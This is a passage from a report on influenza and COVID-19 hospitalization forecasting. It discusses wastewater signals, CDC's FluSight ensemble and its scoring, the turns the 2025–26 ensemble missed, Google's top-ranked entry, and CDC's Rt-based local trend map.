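A model's ranges can contain more outcomes simply by being wider, so the WIS is a better test. EpiFlow also had the lowest WIS overall in the months after the US public health emergency ended in May 2023, when there was less COVID-19. During plateaus, ARIMA did about as well as EpiFlow.

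These results don't show how much of the gain came from wastewater, because EpiFlow's model differs from ARIMA in structure as well as data, and the study did not test it without the wastewater terms. ARIMAX also used the wastewater data, yet its ranges did no better than ARIMA's in surges and worse in the other phases. A leading signal also doesn't always improve forecasts. *Wastewater as an early indicator for short-term forecasting COVID-19 hospitalization in Germany* cites earlier findings that wastewater can lead reported cases by up to 14 days. In the paper's own analysis, wastewater tended to lead national COVID-19 admissions by up to eight days, but adding it to forecasting models brought no statistically significant improvement.

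EpiFlow's test of reporting delays gives better evidence that recent wastewater data improved the forecasts. The forecasts became less accurate when Adiga and colleagues withheld the latest one or two weeks of measurements. The versions with delayed data still beat ARIMA, but this could be due to the older wastewater data, the different model or both.

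## Real-time forecasts for the CDC

The EpiFlow test, like most of those described so far, took place after the season had ended. Even when researchers keep later data out of a model, they can still choose a window length or smoothing method because it suits an outcome they already know. FluSight prevents this by collecting predictions before anyone knows the outcome.

### How the exercise works

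Every Wednesday night during the flu season, teams submit their predictions to a public repository, CDC's *FluSight forecast hub*. It stores each submission, so anyone can check later what a team predicted and when. Once hospitals report their admissions, CDC scores all the models against the same figures.

CDC also produces a persistence baseline and the FluSight ensemble for comparison. The ensemble takes the median of the eligible submissions. Suppose five models put the upper end of their range at 20,000, 25,000, 30,000, 36,000 and 90,000 admissions. The median is 30,000, whereas the average would be 40,200. Using the median prevents a single extreme forecast from distorting the ensemble. But if most models miss a change, the ensemble misses it too, even if one or two models predicted it.

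If a team changes its model during a season, its score for that season's live forecasts covers more than one model and doesn't show how much any one signal contributed. Delphi's *Season summary 2025* (2025) lists three changes to its influenza forecasts between late November 2024 and mid-January 2025. Delphi's finding that emergency visits helped more than searches or wastewater came from separate retrospective tests.

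### The 2025–26 season

For 2025–26, CDC collected forecasts from 22 November to 20 May. According to CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026), 34 teams submitted 53 models. CDC ranked the 39 with at least three quarters of the requested predictions. The unranked models included one from CDC's own forecasting center. Without such a rule, a team could rank well by skipping the hardest weeks.

The ensemble ranked seventh and was one of 12 models that consistently beat the baseline, which repeats last week's number, in all 52 places (the 50 states, Washington DC and the nation as a whole). The other 27 models failed to do so in at least one place. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* reports that only six of 23 models beat the baseline overall in 2021–22, the first season of hospital forecasts.

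CDC's main score, relative WIS, can improve at longer horizons even as a model's forecasts get worse, because the baseline's forecasts also get worse. If a model's WIS is 40 for the current week and 120 three weeks later, while the baseline's is 50 and then 200, the model's relative WIS improves from 0.8 to 0.6 even though its own score is three times as bad. Coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside a model's ranges, doesn't have this problem. The coverage of the ensemble's 95 percent ranges became less reliable at longer horizons in 2022–23.

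### The turns that the ensemble missed

Influenza admissions began to rise in mid-November 2025 and peaked at more than 40,000 in the week ending 27 December. CDC reports that the ensemble's 50 and 95 percent ranges missed both the rise in late December and the fall in mid-January.

In the first miss, the ensemble forecast in CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of December 10, 2025* (2025) put admissions for the peak week between 5,400 and 26,800, seventeen days before that week ended. Actual admissions were about one and a half times the upper end. CDC had correctly announced a likely increase, but a hospital that prepared for the top of the range would still have been short of beds.

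The ensemble's forecasts were slow to reflect the decline after the peak. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of January 7, 2026* (2026) described the national trend as "stable" or "uncertain", and its range for the week ending 24 January went as high as 64,300 admissions. It also warned that forecasts had recently become less accurate. A week later, *Flu Hospital Admissions as of January 14, 2026* (2026) described the trend the same way, but the lower end of the range had dropped from 18,100 to 7,800.

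The table lists these forecasts and one from November 2026. All four are for two weeks after the current week (h = 2, k = 3).

| Date of forecast | Target week ending | Forecast range | Upper end ÷ lower end | CDC's description of the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | 27 December | 5,400–26,800 | 5.0 | Likely increase |
| 7 January 2026 | 24 January | 18,100–64,300 | 3.6 | Stable or uncertain |
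| 14 January 2026 | 31 January | 7,800–43,400 | 5.6 | Stable or uncertain |
| 11 November 2026 | 28 November | 8,300–34,400 | 4.1 | Likely increase |

The December range was already wide, and missing the reported figure added a large penalty to its score. If it was a 95 percent range, its interval score was at least 21,400 + 40 × 13,200 = 549,400. The November 2026 range was wider, but it contained the reported figure, so its interval score was its width, 26,100.

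A faster signal might have helped the December forecast a little, but it probably wouldn't have fixed it. An accurate estimate for the current week would have shortened the extrapolation from three weeks to two. However, Osthus and colleagues found that search-based nowcasts could make short-term forecasts worse in this part of the season, and many FluSight teams already had data on emergency visits.

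### Google's first place

The top-ranked model came from Google, which announced the result in *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations* (Shamsi, 2026). Search data are not documented as an input to the model, and CDC's scores measure only how good the predictions were, so the ranking is not evidence of a comeback for search data eleven years after Google Flu Trends closed.

CDC listed the entry as Google_SAI-FluEns, which suggests an ensemble. Another possible clue is an earlier Google system, described in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025), that searches through many computer programs for one that performs well on a given task. In one test, it forecast COVID-19 admissions in 52 US states and territories for the current week and the next three. The system checked candidate programs on one block of past weeks, then used the result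 to predict the following block. It also rebuilt models that other teams had submitted and combined them into hybrids.

If the influenza entry came from similar work, which is unconfirmed, its advantage may come from how Google selected and combined models rather than from data that other teams lacked.

Finishing first in one season is also limited evidence that a model will do so again. With 39 entries, the best score probably reflects some luck as well as skill. The comparison may not be repeated soon, because Google wasn't among the 36 groups that contributed to the ensemble on 11 November 2026.

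### The forecast of 11 November 2026

On that date, CDC expected between 8,300 and 34,400 admissions in the week ending 28 November, three weeks after the latest hospital data.

Endemicity's *Influenza* (2026), a site that republishes CDC's hospital data, gives 17,955 admissions for the target week. This figure is from a secondary source and may still change, but it is far enough inside the range that an ordinary revision wouldn't move it outside. The site also reports a 75 percent rise in three weeks, which implies about 10,300 admissions in the week ending 7 November.

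The range therefore ran from a fall of about a fifth to more than a tripling, equivalent to steady weekly growth of between −7 and +50 percent. Actual growth averaged about 20 percent a week.

For a hospital with 20 influenza admissions in the latest week, the same proportions give a range of 16 to 67, and the national outcome corresponds to 35. A manager would have prepared for nearly twice as many patients as came by staffing for the top of the range, and for fewer than half by staffing for the bottom. A single hospital's admissions also vary more than the national total, so its real range should be wider.

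A range like this can support a public statement that influenza will probably increase. It can also support preparations that waste little if they turn out to be unnecessary, such as checking stocks of antivirals or asking which staff could work extra shifts. This range also made a repeat of the previous winter's peak, above 40,000, look unlikely by the end of November, but a hospital couldn't use it to decide how many beds to open.

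One success doesn't show that the ranges are well calibrated. Comparing the forecast with a simpler method is more informative. Repeating the latest figure, about 10,300, would have given an estimate 43 percent too low, so a model had plenty of room to do better.

This case also gives a rough idea of what a perfect nowcast could have added. Gibbs reported 11,734 admissions for the week ending 14 November, the current week when teams made the forecast. If forecasters had known that number in advance, they could have calculated growth of about 14 percent from the week before. Extending it for two more weeks gives about 15,300 admissions, which is 15 percent too low. The remaining error arises because growth sped up to about 24 percent a week, and no measurement of the current week could have shown that directly. (The calculation mixes figures from different releases, so it is only approximate.)

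Later forecasts were no more precise. For the week ending 12 December, the CDC expected influenza to account for between 2 and 9.2 percent of emergency department visits. The upper end is more than four times the lower, a spread similar to that of the ranges for admissions.

### Model type, data and experience

Hines and colleagues analyzed ten seasons of FluSight submissions to find out what makes a forecast accurate. They compared statistical models, which extend patterns in past data, with mechanistic models, which simulate transmission, and with machine learning and hybrid models.

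No type of model was consistently best. Statistical models generally did better than mechanistic and machine learning models in the seasons when teams predicted ILI, but not consistently after the switch to hospital admissions. The target, the scoring method and the participating teams all changed between the two periods, so this difference doesn't show that machine learning caught up.

Ensembles performed better overall across seasons, and CDC's own ensemble was among the top forecasts every year. Teams that had taken part for longer also tended to be more accurate, and this association was statistically significant in four seasons. Practice may explain this, since teams learn how the data behave and which of their ideas fail. But teams with poor results may also be more likely to drop out, which would produce the same pattern even if no team improved.

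These comparisons don't separate models by the data they use, so they can't show whether proxy signals improve accuracy. A statistical model may use only past admissions, or it may add searches, emergency visits or wastewater. Teams that add a signal also tend to differ from other teams in their methods and experience. As noted earlier, the two most accurate models in FluSight's second year used no internet data, but they might have been more accurate with it.

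FluSight could show whether a signal improves forecasts if teams submitted each model with and without it. Both versions would face the same deadlines and the same incomplete data, and nobody could pick the better one afterwards. Until then, the strongest evidence about individual signals comes from controlled comparisons outside FluSight, most of them retrospective.

Ensembles have also performed well in Europe. In 2023, the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control launched RespiCast, a forecasting hub that covers ILI and a broader category, acute respiratory infections, in 26 countries. *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2025) reports on forecasts one to four weeks ahead for the winters of 2023–24 and 2024–25. The ensemble beat both a persistence baseline and the individual models in most countries and forecasting rounds.

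RespiCast's ranges were reliable overall but tended to be too narrow, particularly in some countries. The ensemble's advantage also shrank in some weeks, probably because fewer teams took part, the data were noisy or late, or the epidemic was changing. RespiCast's scores can't show whether European forecasts are better than American ones, because RespiCast forecasts visits to doctors while FluSight mainly forecasts hospital admissions.

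### CDC's local trend map

FluSight does not forecast admissions below the state level. In October 2026, news outlets reported that CDC had launched a website with more localized information. WSB-TV's *The CDC says it can now predict flu surges earlier than ever* (2026) reports CDC's claim that the tool identifies state-level outbreak peaks two to three weeks earlier than previous approaches, and community-level peaks up to a week and a half earlier.

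CDC first published its *Current Epidemic Trends (Based on Rt)* page in August 2024 and has since extended it to local areas. The page shows the probability that infections are growing now, so in this report's terms it is a nowcast of the trend, not a forecast of the peak.

The estimate depends on the reproduction number, Rₜ, which is the average number of people whom each currently infectious person infects. Infections grow when Rₜ is above 1 and decline when it is below 1. CDC's *Behind the Model* explains how the agency estimates it from emergency department visits:

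1. Use past reporting delays to estimate how many visits the most recent days will have once all reports are in.
2. Project the number of visits for the next two weeks.
3. Shift the series back by the average time from infection to visit. For influenza, symptoms take about 1.5 days to appear and the visit follows about 3.5 days later, so the shift is about five days.
4. Compare the estimated infections on each day with the earlier infections that could have caused them. This gives a range of possible values for Rₜ, and the share of that range above 1 is the probability of growth.

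People infected today reach the emergency department about five days later, on average. CDC therefore needs a short forecast of visits to produce a nowcast of infections, so descriptions of the tool can easily confuse the forecast with the nowcast.

Given CDC's figures for the time between one influenza infection and the next, growth of 10 percent a week corresponds to an Rₜ of about 1.05, and a weekly doubling to about 1.4. A small error in Rₜ can therefore make a slow rise look like a decline, so CDC uses five categories based on the probability that infections are growing. Infections are "growing" if that probability is above 90 percent, "likely growing" from 75 to 90 percent, "not changing" from 25 to 75 percent, "likely declining" from 10 to 25 percent, and "declining" below 10 percent.

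*CDC launches new respiratory virus tracker to predict local outbreaks* (Halliburton, 2026) reports that Missouri's probability of influenza growth was above 99 percent in October. One group of counties in the middle of the state had a probability of 77 percent, labeled "likely growing". Another had 58 percent and was labeled "not changing", although a probability near one half may only mean that the direction is unclear from the data. The state had recorded 34 influenza admissions in the first week of the month. The map shows only the direction of change, so growth can be nearly certain even when it starts from a very low level.

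Local data are sparse, so the model also uses data from other areas in the state and from nearby areas across state lines. It gives more weight to areas with more commuting to and from the local area. A rise in a large city can therefore raise the estimate for a smaller place before many people there are ill. Much like the transmission models that linked US states, the model uses mobility data to share information between places, but its commuting figures come from a census survey and contain no information about the current week.

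A nowcast could reveal a peak two or three weeks sooner than official figures without predicting it. Suppose infections peak on Wednesday 2 December. Emergency visits peak around Monday the 7th, so the week of 6–12 December has the most visits. The first lower weekly total is for 13–19 December, and officials who rely on weekly figures may not see it until about the 23rd, three weeks after infections began to fall. A nowcast that detected the fall in infections within a few days would be more than two weeks earlier.

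The evidence for such a gain is limited. CDC found that its current method matched or exceeded the previous one at predicting visits one week ahead in 2024–25, but this is weak evidence of how early it recognises a peak. CDC's *Partnership Spotlight* describes a test with New Mexico's health department, in which Rₜ estimates, used with other measures, were a reliable early sign of increases in COVID-19. When visits fell, according to CDC, the estimates confirmed that transmission had also fallen. Recognising a peak requires detecting a decrease, so the test is better evidence for early warning of a rise than for early recognition of a peak. It also used CDC's previous method and concerned COVID-19 rather than influenza.

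Local influenza forecasts exist elsewhere. MADMC's *Comparative guide to influenza modeling tools* (2026), from a modelling centre at the University of Minnesota, lists the Flu MetroCast Hub, which predicts the percentage of emergency visits due to influenza or ILI up to three weeks ahead. The hub covers only some states and metropolitan areas, but it gives planners there an expected level of illness as well as whether it is expected to rise or fall.
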